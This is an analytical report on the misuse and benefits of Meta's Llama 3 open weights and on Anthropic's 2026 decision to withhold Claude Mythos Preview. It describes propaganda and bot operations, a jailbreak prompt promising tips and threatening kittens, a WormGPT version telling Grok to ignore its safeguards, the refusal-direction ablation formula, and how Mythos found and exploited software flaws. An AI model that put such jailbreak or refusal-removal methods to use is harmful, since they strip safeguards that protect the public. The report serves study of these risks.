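The network's clearest gain from running its own model was that no provider could close its account, read its requests or warn investigators about them. Clint Watts, who led Microsoft's threat analysis, told the Post that Dougan knew that producing more in-house made him less likely to be detected or cut off. The GRU thought a provider's control was worth paying to avoid, which suggests that hosted access had been causing the network real difficulty, although such control is sometimes only a nuisance because a banned customer can often open another account.

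Dougan probably did not switch to save money. If each of the 19,000 early articles required the model to read 1,000 tokens and write 1,000, the whole set would have cost about $760 at OpenAI's early-2024 prices for GPT-4 Turbo ($10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written). The server and the apartment housing it almost certainly cost more, although each extra article on a private server is nearly free.

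The network may have met fewer refusals, but refusals had not hindered it much before. OpenAI's models had already written cynically about NATO and favourably about Russia when the operators asked. A request to rewrite a news story from a political viewpoint is hard to distinguish from ordinary editing. Dougan's complaint was about bias, which he hoped to correct by training a model on Russian articles. He said only that he had asked TASS for the articles, so he may never have done the training.

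Recorded Future thought the switch was also making it harder for the network to avoid mistakes, because removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. The network's sites contained error messages from a model that had failed to produce text in the format the operators wanted. These messages helped investigators identify the sites as fake.

After the switch, CopyCop grew from 12 known sites in early 2024 to hundreds in 2025, and added Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Being able to generate text cheaply, without a provider monitoring it, probably made this easier. But OpenAI's models could also write in those languages, and the new server helped the network restore a blocked site and add new ones, so the growth doesn't show how much the language model contributed. Recorded Future described the changes in the network's methods as "marginal improvements".

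CopyCop could have gained this independence without Llama 3. Developers had already published uncensored versions of Llama 2 and of models from the French company Mistral, though these would have produced somewhat worse writing. The marginal risk of Llama 3 in this case was therefore small, but the marginal risk of open weights in general was larger, which is another instance of the "boiling frog" effect.

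The network remained active after it was publicized. Clemson University's *Media Forensics Hub Reports* include a 2026 study of the network's attempts to influence Hungary's parliamentary election that year.

### Political bots that made the same switch

A second operation stopped using OpenAI's models at about the same time. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) documents at least 686 X accounts that posted automatic replies, mostly to support Republican candidates in American elections. In May 2024, one account told a senator that it was an AI language model trained by OpenAI. From June, the accounts began signing posts as Dolphin, the name of a family of uncensored models that includes one of the two models CopyCop may have used.

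This may not be a case of Llama misuse. Dolphin's maker, Eric Hartford, has released versions built on several companies' models, and Linvill and Warren could not tell which version the accounts used. The web pages they cite describe versions built on Mistral's models. The case is still useful evidence about alternatives to Llama, because an operator who wanted to leave OpenAI in June 2024 had suitable models from more than one company.

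Even an uncensored model sometimes refused requests. The operator seems to have used instructions that Hartford published, which promised the model a $2,000 tip for each request it obeyed and told it that a kitten would die each time it refused. One post contained an apology that writing the tweet went against the model's programming, followed by a claim that the answer would save kittens.

The accounts' output rose sharply in mid-June, around the time of the switch, though the presidential debate later that month gave the operator another reason to post more. By September the accounts had made over 130,000 posts but received only 5,584 likes and reposts, about one for every 23 posts. A typical post got a few dozen views. Linvill and Warren thought the operator was probably American and compared the replies to yard signs, which people see in passing. With an open model, the operator no longer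 needed OpenAI, but X could still remove the accounts. Collier reports in *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda* that X removed many of them after NBC News asked about them.

### A surveillance tool and Chinese military research

In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, whose users were working on a social media monitoring tool. In their sales pitches, described in OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025), they said the tool would search X, Facebook, Telegram and other networks for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to join human rights protests in Western countries, and pass the results to the Chinese authorities. One user asked ChatGPT to correct the tool's code, which most often named Llama 3.1 8B as the model for the analysis.

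This case has the clearest evidence of a specific Llama 3 version, because the name was in the code. The evidence of harm is much weaker. The users claimed that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain, but OpenAI could not verify this or tell whether anyone had run the tool.

OpenAI found the project only because its developers used ChatGPT to correct the code, rather than doing it themselves or with a downloaded model. The same user mentioned models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the developers had alternatives to Llama. Sorting posts by subject is an ordinary task, and a hosted model would probably do it too, at least until its provider learned who the customer was.

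The Chinese military research that Reuters reported in November 2024 attracted more attention, but it did not involve Llama 3. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper by six researchers, some of them at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. The researchers had fine-tuned a 13B Llama model on 100,000 military dialogues to make ChatBIT, a model for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions.

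Reuters called the model underlying ChatBIT Llama 2 but dated its release to February 2023, five months before Llama 2 came out. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) also calls it Llama 2 but cites Meta's paper on the first LLaMA. If the model was the first LLaMA, which Meta had tried to restrict, ChatBIT would be an example of failed restrictions rather than of what followed an open release.

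Cheung reports that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose model also built on Llama, in tests of military questions. In one example, it correctly described a US Army laboratory that Vicuna got wrong. A model trained on military dialogues should do better on such questions, so the result is weak evidence of its value to an army. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 dialogues a drop in the ocean beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Fine-tuning needs far less data than training from scratch, so her comparison was not quite fair. Reuters found no evidence that the army had put ChatBIT into service.

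Other Chinese researchers used Llama 2. A team at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, used it to help choose ways of jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat, and reported a 25–31% improvement in the simulation's score. Researchers at the arms company NORINCO used the 70B version in their work on simulated forces. Police researchers described using Llama to process large amounts of data, though Reuters did not say which version.

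Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. Days later it promoted Llama for American national security work. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the published licence still banned military use, but Meta could grant the US government an exception.

Chinese forces soon had a domestic replacement for Llama. Recorded Future (2025) judged that the army very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025, and the Jamestown Foundation described contracts for military AI tools later that year. Reuters saw a dozen army tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* (2025). Withholding Llama 3 would have made little difference to these buyers after the start of 2025. The military papers do not address whether Llama had helped Chinese companies build their own models.

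### Tools sold to criminals

In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks (2025) described Nytheon AI, a service that offers uncensored models to criminals. Its main writing and coding model was a version of Llama 3.2, a later release in the Llama 3 family. Someone else had already altered this version for uncensored fiction and role-play, and Nytheon's operators adopted it. SC Media adds that the service also included Llama 3.2's image-reading model and a nearly unaltered Llama 3 8B, which let customers compare its answers with those of the uncensored models.

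Cato found that criminals were packaging Llama 3 for sale, but did not report any fraud or break-in that a customer carried out with it. The same service also used models from Google, Alibaba and the start-up Reka AI, so it would still have had models to offer if every Llama model had been removed.

Criminals also used tools built on models other than Llama. Unit 42 says that WormGPT, which appeared in July 2023, reportedly used GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that later tools sold under the same name used Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok. The Grok version seemed to send customers' requests to xAI's model with instructions to ignore its safeguards, so criminals could sometimes get what they wanted from a hosted model. Cisco Talos found that uncensored models, such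 as a version of Llama 2, were easy to obtain and run, but that the larger ones, which usually give better results, needed more powerful computers.

Several critics had expected Llama to cause a wave of personalised spam and phishing. If it did, nobody has publicly traced a particular campaign to Llama 3. Nor has anyone publicly traced a particular case of sexual abuse to it. Most documented cases of AI-assisted sexual abuse involve image generators, and Llama 3 produces only text, though an abuser could privately use it to write grooming messages or abuse material.

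| Actor | Llama version | Evidence | Harm shown | Available alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop | Probably an altered Llama-3-8B | Dougan's remarks, his script and slips in articles (Recorded Future) | False stories reached millions, but Llama's share is unknown | OpenAI's models, with interruptions; other open models |
| Political bots on X | Unknown, and perhaps not Llama | Posts signed "Dolphin" (Linvill and Warren) | Over 130,000 deceptive posts with little response | Dolphin versions built on Mistral's models |
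| Developers of a surveillance tool, probably in China | Llama 3.1 8B | Code pasted into ChatGPT (OpenAI) | None confirmed | Qwen and DeepSeek |
| Academy of Military Science | First LLaMA or Llama 2, 13B | Published paper (Pomfret and Pang) | None; no sign of use in service | Other open models; DeepSeek from 2025 |
| AVIC and NORINCO | Llama 2 | Published papers (Cheung) | None; simulations only | Other open models; DeepSeek from 2025 |
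| Nytheon AI | Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 | Investigation of the service (Cato Networks) | No victim identified | Gemma 3, Qwen2 and Reka Flash 3 |

### Whether the absence of worse cases can be trusted

No known mass-casualty attack or major cyberattack has been the work of someone using Llama 3. How reassuring this is depends on how likely such a case would be to come to light. Let d be the chance that investigators both discover an incident and link it to Llama 3. If n incidents have occurred and each has the same independent chance of discovery,

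probability of no recorded case = (1 − d)ⁿ

Suppose investigators would trace one in a thousand frauds committed with Llama 3 back to the model. After 1,000 such frauds, there would be a 37% chance that none had been recorded, and after 3,000 the chance would still be about 5%. If they would trace half of all mass-casualty attacks committed with it, there would be only a 6% chance that four attacks left no recorded case. These values of d are invented, but the contrast is realistic. People notice a mass-casualty attack at once, and the police search the attacker's computers. A fraud victim may never realise that a language model wrote the messages, and has no way of knowing which model it was.

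Major cyberattacks fall between these extremes. The victim usually knows about the attack, but the attacker may never be caught, and investigators can seldom tell from malicious code which model helped to write it. The lack of known cases is therefore evidence that Llama 3 has not caused a spectacular attack, but weaker evidence that it has not helped with parts of ordinary ones.

Most of the known cases came to light through mistakes, so reports of misuse would miss a careful operator with a downloaded model. Dougan talked about his methods in public, the bots signed their posts with the name of their model, and the surveillance developers took their code to a company that could read it. In 2025, investigators found another network of political bots on X through its operators' errors, and Futurism wrote that more competent groups were probably avoiding detection.

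Fraud is the clearest example of how much a provider's logs affect the record of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes romance and investment scams in detail, including one in which scammers approached American men in their forties who worked in medicine by replying to their posts about golf. OpenAI knows this because the scammers used ChatGPT, but a provider sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the same group may use different models at different stages, so a scam that OpenAI discovers could also have involved Llama without anyone finding out.

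## The benefits of Llama 3's open release, and who received them

Meta cannot observe the helpful uses of a downloaded model any better than the harmful ones, so it has promoted Llama mainly with download counts. Meta's *With 10x growth since 2023, Llama is the leading engine* (2024) put the total at nearly 350 million in August 2024, and *The future of AI* (2024) put it at more than 650 million that December. Meta published *Celebrating 1 Billion Downloads of Llama* (2025) in March 2025, and a later Meta advertisement, *New research*, claimed 1.2 billion.

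These figures cover every Llama model since February 2023, not just Llama 3. The December figure also includes derivatives, which are models other people made by altering Llama.

### What a download counts

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), an independent study of about 1,500 leading open models on Hugging Face, counted 476.0 million Llama downloads between November 2023 and March 2026, less than half the number Meta had claimed a year earlier. Meta may have included other websites, derivatives and the months before November 2023, but it did not explain in its announcement how it counted.

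Lambert and Brand also give figures for individual models as of May 2026. The table adds up those figures for the Llama models that ranked among the ten most downloaded of their size.

| Release | Models in the top ten for their size | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | 7B, 13B, 70B | 51.6 million |
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | 8B and 70B | 93.8 million |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | 8B, 70B, 405B | 198.5 million |
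| Llama 3.2 (September 2024) | 1B, 3B, 11B | 180.9 million |
| Llama 3.3 (December 2024) | 70B | 11.9 million |

About 90% of these downloads are of Llama 3 and its later versions. The total is higher than 476.0 million, perhaps because it is two months more recent and because Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from their older data.

Even a careful count of downloads is weak evidence of benefit. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, whether it comes from a person or a program. The pre-trained 405B model has 20.6 million downloads. If each had been a full copy of 810 gigabytes, Hugging Face would have sent nearly 17 billion gigabytes of a model that few people have the hardware to run. Most of those requests probably came from automated systems or fetched only part of the files.

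*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, the automatic tests of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Each test downloads a small, old model from Meta that hardly anyone uses. Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, tried to remove this effect by counting each user at most once a day. By that count, 851,000 models of all kinds had a total of 2.2 billion downloads in just over five years.

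Counts can also be too low. A company may download Llama once, keep its own copy and use it to serve millions of customers.

### Who used Llama, and what they saved

Llama was the leading open model for about a year. Its share of new derivative models on Hugging Face peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. They also measured use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. In January 2025, Llama models handled 37.4% of the text processed by the ten most used open models there. By August of that year, no Llama model was in the top ten.

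The most careful estimate of savings covers open models in general, not just Llama. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) used OpenRouter's prices and test scores to estimate how much people could save by choosing the best model for their money. They found that closed models handled about 80% of the text, even though they cost six times as much on average and performed only slightly better. If everyone who used a closed model had switched whenever an open one was both cheaper and better, they would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025.

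That figure is an estimate of savings that people could have made but didn't. Nagle and Yue also estimated that existing users of open models would have lost only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year by moving to closed ones. Llama's share of that is unknown but probably small, since it dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten during the months they studied.

Both estimates extrapolate from a marketplace with less than 1% of the market. They leave out models that people run on their own machines or have fine-tuned, and these are the uses for which people most need the weights. The larger estimate also ignores the cost of switching, as Nagle acknowledged to Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*

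Other evidence on savings is weaker. Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025) reports that two-thirds of surveyed organisations believed open models were cheaper to deploy. Meta commissioned the study from the Linux Foundation, where Nagle is chief economist, and ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper* covered the criticism that followed. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025), which has no stated link to Meta, compared models for marking essays and found that Llama 3 and other open models cost 15 to 17 times less than GPT-4 for comparable work. But GPT-4 was the most expensive of the eight models compared, so a customer moving from a cheaper closed model would have saved less.

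Many of Meta's own success stories did not obviously depend on open weights. Spotify used Llama to write short explanations of its music recommendations, which a hosted model could probably have done too. The case for releasing the weights is stronger for people who needed to keep their data on their own systems, retrain the model heavily or study its internal workings.

### A hospital in Seoul

Severance Hospital in Seoul could not use ChatGPT for patients' notes because Korean rules require hospitals to keep medical records on servers inside the country. *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hospital instead began a project in June 2024, two months after Meta released Llama 3, to run an altered version of the 8B model on its own machines. Doctors started using the model in November. The project cost less than $1.5 million.

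*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts a summary of the visit from the patient's records when an emergency doctor asks for one. The doctor then corrects and approves the draft. In a test with six doctors and 50 past cases, the median time to write a note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.0. Three other doctors, who did not know how each note had been written, scored the assisted notes higher than the unassisted ones for completeness (4.23 out of 5 against 4.03) and usefulness (4.17 against 3.85).

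The doctors wrote every note by hand first, then returned to the same cases after an hour's break, so they may have been faster the second time partly because they remembered the patients. Meta's hacking trial had a similar weakness. Six of the 50 drafts also left something out, and one described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted the invented treatment, but the least experienced did not.

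*Shifts in emergency physicians' attitudes toward large language model-based documentation*, by Lee, Song and colleagues, found a larger saving in daily use. Eight doctors estimated that a note took them 127.5 seconds before the system arrived and 42.8 seconds five weeks afterwards. The doctors had volunteered for the study and gave these times from memory. Each wrote about 11 notes a day, so the system saved them about 15 minutes a day each by their own estimates, or about 7 minutes at the speeds in the earlier test.

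The hospital also uses the model to draft pre-surgery assessments, where it did less well. Two doctors rated 100 drafts and judged that the draft would worsen medical decisions in 16.5% of their ratings and improve them in 34.5%.

Hospitals do not always need a model's weights to protect their records. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of London hospitals that used GPT-4 through a private connection, after removing names and dates from the records. Doctors would have signed eight of GPT-4's nine test summaries, most after minor changes. The provider's filters blocked some medical notes as violent until the hospitals arranged different settings.

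Companies and governments have similar reasons to keep data on systems they control. Meta reported that Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, chose Llama for customer support partly to keep its customers' data private. It also said that ministries in India and Argentina were building public services on Llama, but gave no results for any of them.

### Retraining for Korean and for medicine

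The Seoul hospital needed a model that could read notes that mixed Korean and English medical terms. A Korean company, Saltlux, had already trained Llama 3 8B on 1.5 terabytes of general text to improve its Korean. The hospital's team trained that version on a further 90 gigabytes of medical text, then fine-tuned it on 300 examples of each kind of document.

On questions from Korea's licensing exams for doctors, nurses and pharmacists, the hospital's retrained model scored 55.8%. The best of the other open models in the comparison, Llama 2 70B, scored 53.1% despite being nearly nine times as large. On English medical questions, the hospital's model scored 75.2% and the leading specialist model scored 81.6%. Kim and colleagues did not report a score for the original Llama 3 8B, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the retraining and how much from starting with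 a newer model.

In *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, a hospital team fine-tuned Llama 3 on 14,479 letters about patients receiving radiotherapy. The fine-tuned model learned the hospital's style, including the correct titles for its doctors. An unaltered Llama model produced nothing usable when the team asked it to summarise a case. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the hospital would have had to send them its patients' letters.

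These benefits need the same marginal test as the harms. CopyCop and the hospitals both had other open models to choose from. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* compared three open models at a Swiss hospital, including Llama 3.1 70B. A fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x7B performed best. Mistral had released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023, before any version of Llama 3 came out. Without Llama 3, the Korean team and the propagandists would probably both have started with somewhat weaker models.

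### Research inside the model

Two months after Meta released Llama 3, Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues used it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) to study how safety training works. As a model reads a request, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded these for harmful and harmless requests and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, which they scaled to a length of one and called r̂. They could then remove that direction from any activation x:

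x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

The term x · r̂ measures how far x points in the refusal direction, and the formula subtracts that much of the direction from x. With the direction removed, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests but performed about as well as before on most ordinary tests. Adding the direction instead made the models refuse harmless requests. The method worked on all 13 models tested, including Llama 3 8B and 70B.

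Like the studies of GPT-2's internal workings, this work required the weights. The result helps safety research by showing how shallow refusal training can be, but it also makes misuse easier by giving anyone with the weights a quick way to remove refusals without fine-tuning. Only 5 of the 13 models were Llama models, two of them Llama 3, and the conclusion would probably have been the same without them.

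Llama's wider use in research is easier to measure. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles and used software to separate those that used a language model from those that only mentioned one. In 2024, 58.7% of the papers that used several families of models included a Llama model. That share fell to 41.3% in the first half of 2026, but the field had grown so much that it still came to 11,963 papers. Another 1,382 papers used only Llama.

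This is the best independent evidence that Llama produced something of value, although it covers all versions of Llama and the software makes some mistakes. It also doesn't show how many researchers needed the weights, because someone who compares ten models' exam scores can use hosted versions of all of them.

### What DeepSeek took from Llama

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It also published six smaller models, four built on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Llama 3. DeepSeek fine-tuned these on about 800,000 examples written by R1, so that they learned to reason in a similar way. Meta's licence required the names of models built on Llama 3 to begin with "Llama", but DeepSeek called the larger of its two Llama models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

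These models transferred knowledge from a Chinese model, R1, into an American one, Llama, although people sometimes cite them as proof that Llama helped China catch up. DeepSeek gained a convenient way to reach people who could not run R1 itself, and American developers gained a better version of Llama. DeepSeek did not depend on Llama to reach those people. Lambert and Brand record 24.7 million downloads of the Qwen 32B version, compared with 4.6 million of the Llama 70B version.

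DeepSeek built R1 on its own earlier model, V3. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, while Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters for every token, so R1 cannot be an altered Llama.

There is better evidence that Llama helped DeepSeek at an earlier stage. *DeepSeek LLM* (January 2024) says that the detailed design of the company's first large language model mostly followed Llama's. This saved DeepSeek from finding a good design by trial and error. But the paper appeared before Llama 3, and DeepSeek could have learned the design from Meta's published papers without the weights.

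The timing is also consistent with Llama 3 having helped Chinese developers. Lambert and Brand found that the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024. Five months earlier, Meta had released the 405B model, published a detailed account of its training, and allowed developers to train other models on its answers. A Chinese company could have used all three, but it could also have collected answers from hosted American models, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek trained V3 on Llama's. Llama probably helped Chinese developers get started in 2023, but the evidence that Llama 3 made much difference after that is weak.

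### American defence agencies

In November 2024, Meta made an exception to its ban on military use, allowing US defence and national security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir to use Llama. The agencies could run it on closed networks that no outside company can reach, which is an advantage for secret work.

Meta presented the move as a benefit of openness, but it could have achieved the same thing by giving the weights only to the agencies, under contract. No agency has published results showing what it gained from Llama, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

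### Why Meta became more careful

In December 2024, Meta was still arguing for openness without reservation. Manohar Paluri, one of its vice-presidents, called it "ridiculous" to imagine a world in which companies keep AI closed (Hays, 2024, *The debate over open versus closed AI models is ‘ridiculous’*). When the interviewer asked about safety, Paluri talked about the benefits instead.

On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published a letter about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He named no ability or test result that would stop Meta from publishing a model. The same day, he told investors that Meta would keep publishing some leading models. He added that some models were becoming too large for most people to use, and that releasing those might mainly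 help competitors. He also mentioned safety concerns.

Meta's strongest models of 2026 belong to a new series called Muse. Developers use them through Meta's servers, and the company does not appear to have published their weights.

Business explains the timing better than safety does. Llama 4, released in April 2025, did badly, and developers on OpenRouter had largely abandoned Llama by August. Meta was therefore getting less of what it had hoped to gain from openness, such as free improvements by outsiders and influence over the tools everyone used. Its costs were also rising. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta expected to spend as much as $40 billion on buildings and equipment across all its businesses in 2024, and significantly more in 2025. A company that sells access to its models also has a reason not to give them away. Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that this reason did not apply to Meta.

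In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimated from Hugging Face data that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs to a developer. Developers who publish their models must therefore expect a later reward, such as a large community that builds on their work. If that is right, a developer whose community is leaving has little reason to keep publishing its models.

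Zuckerberg's safety concern may still be sincere, since he set his condition about a "qualitative change" in ability before any of these setbacks. But without a definition of that change, nobody outside the company can check whether Muse has reached it.

### Whether openness keeps a country ahead

Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that an open approach would give America and its allies a lasting lead. For about a year, the download figures supported this claim. After Llama 3 appeared, American developers accounted for more than half of the downloads and new derivatives that Lambert and Brand tracked. Chinese developers took the lead in total downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American developers. In December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

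Part of this change reflects what people in China use. Dunivin looked at papers from 2026 that relied on one family of models, and adjusted for factors such as research field. Of those with an author at a Chinese institution, 37.1% used a Chinese open model. Of those with no visible link to China, 9.2% did, while 18.5% used an open model from elsewhere.

Commercial developers may have moved further toward open models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models from the four leading American laboratories handled 23% of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026, although the amount of text they processed was still growing. A year earlier, closed models had handled about 80%. OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch between models, so the change in the whole market was probably smaller.

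The argument for openness tends to combine the claim that a country that publishes its models will have the best ones with the claim that publishing wins users and influence abroad. The most capable publicly available models of late 2026 are still American, but their developers keep the weights private, so openness is not what keeps America ahead. Llama's success in 2024 and Qwen's since then support the second claim, but they also show that users leave quickly when a better free model appears.

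Nagle told Eastwood that countries with little money will build on open models, and that American influence may shrink if all of those models come from China. That has not happened yet. When the Seoul doctors wanted a more reliable replacement for Llama 3, they named Google's MedGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, both American and free to download.

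## Two decisions of 2026: Claude Mythos Preview held back, Kimi K3.1 Pro published

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Jack Clark had both worked at OpenAI when it held back GPT-2. In October, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. It published the weights on 4 November, after removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The main worry in both cases was hacking, which is easier to test for than the effects of fake news because an attack either breaks into its target or fails.

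### What Anthropic held back, and from whom

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the restriction. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic thought AI models could now find and exploit such flaws better than all but the most skilled people. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to do something the software's makers did not intend, such as taking control of a computer. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says the company worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into the parts of an attack and combine those parts.

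Anthropic gave eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, access to the model to search for flaws in their own systems. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It restricted them all to cybersecurity work and offered up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. OpenAI had four outside partners for GPT-2, all academic.

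The partners used Mythos Preview through hosted access. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, separate programs watched for suspicious requests, such as one to build a computer worm. They did not block anything, because Anthropic wanted vetted defenders to work freely, but the company could cut off a partner that abused the model. OpenAI had no such control over partners who had a copy of GPT-2.

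Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for assessing severe risks, did not require this restriction. The company judged that the risk of catastrophe was low in the areas it assessed under the policy, which were chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developer's wishes, and automated AI research. Like OpenAI in 2019, it used its discretion, and outsiders had no written threshold to check the decision against. But Anthropic did name a condition for wider release, which OpenAI had not done in February 2019. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous output, and it planned to try these on a less capable model.

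### Two months or four

In October, Amodei said that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February and did not make them generally available until June. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as a four-month delay. Counted from the public announcement, the delay was about two months. Both counts end on 9 June, when Anthropic put a version called Claude Fable 5 on general sale, according to mythos.one's *Claude Mythos Release Date and What We Know So Far*.

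| Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February: Anthropic's staff begin using an early version | 9 June: Fable 5 goes on sale | 105 days |
| 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 9 June: Fable 5 goes on sale | 63 days |
| 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | General sale without the limits on hacking | Still withheld in December 2026 |

Amodei was listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, so it made sense for him to count from February. But every developer tests a model before selling it, so only part of those 105 days was a sacrifice. The 63 days are more comparable with the 264 days OpenAI took between announcing GPT-2 and releasing the full model.

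The US government then interrupted the sale. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. If Fable 5 was one of the two, as seems likely, steady public access began 85 days after the April announcement, though the government imposed the last three weeks of that delay.

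OpenAI eventually published the model it had withheld, but Anthropic did not. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the June launch, described the limits on Fable 5's users as unprecedented. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Fable models have safeguards that block or limit their work in risky areas, while Mythos models go only to vetted organisations. The two November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, so Anthropic can sell most of its abilities widely and keep the riskiest for selected customers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't enforce that distinction.

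### What Anthropic could show

OpenAI's case that GPT-2 would cause harm was almost entirely conjecture, whereas Anthropic had working exploits. Nicholas Carlini, who had shown in 2020 that GPT-2 memorised people's phone numbers, had since joined Anthropic and helped to test the new model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a simple method. The testers put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and left it to work. They assigned each copy of the model a different file so that the copies would not all find the same flaw. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

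One of the flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked where each reported range ended but not where it began. An attacker could choose a starting number extreme enough to overflow the computer's arithmetic, so that the number counted as both below the gap and above everything received so far. The computer would then delete the only gap on its list and try to add another to the deleted entry, which crashed the machine. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and found several dozen other problems.

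Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. If these successes came from the 250 attempts described in the system card, Mythos Preview's success rate was 72%.

Anthropic reported two qualifications to the Firefox result. First, the test left out some of Firefox's defences, including the barrier that normally stops an attack from spreading beyond the browser. Second, almost all of the 181 successful exploits used the same two flaws, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had already fixed in the next version. Mythos Preview was still a large improvement over Opus 4.6. It could use four different flaws to take control, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and that one unreliably.

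Outside testers found similar strengths and limits. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated company network attack that the testers thought would take an expert more than 10 hours. But the simulated networks had weak security and no active defenders. The model failed in a simulation of industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment.

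Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit overnight and had a complete, working one the next morning. There was no comparison group, so these anecdotes can't measure uplift, but they are a striking contrast to Meta's hacking trial, in which no novice finished a challenge even with Llama 3.

At first, outsiders could check very little of this. Maintainers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some flaws, Anthropic instead published a hash, a short code calculated from the document containing the details. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company already had it in April.

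A hash shows that a report existed, but not that the flaw in it was serious. Anthropic hired security contractors to check severity. They reviewed 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. The claim of thousands of serious flaws depends on the unreviewed reports being about as accurate.

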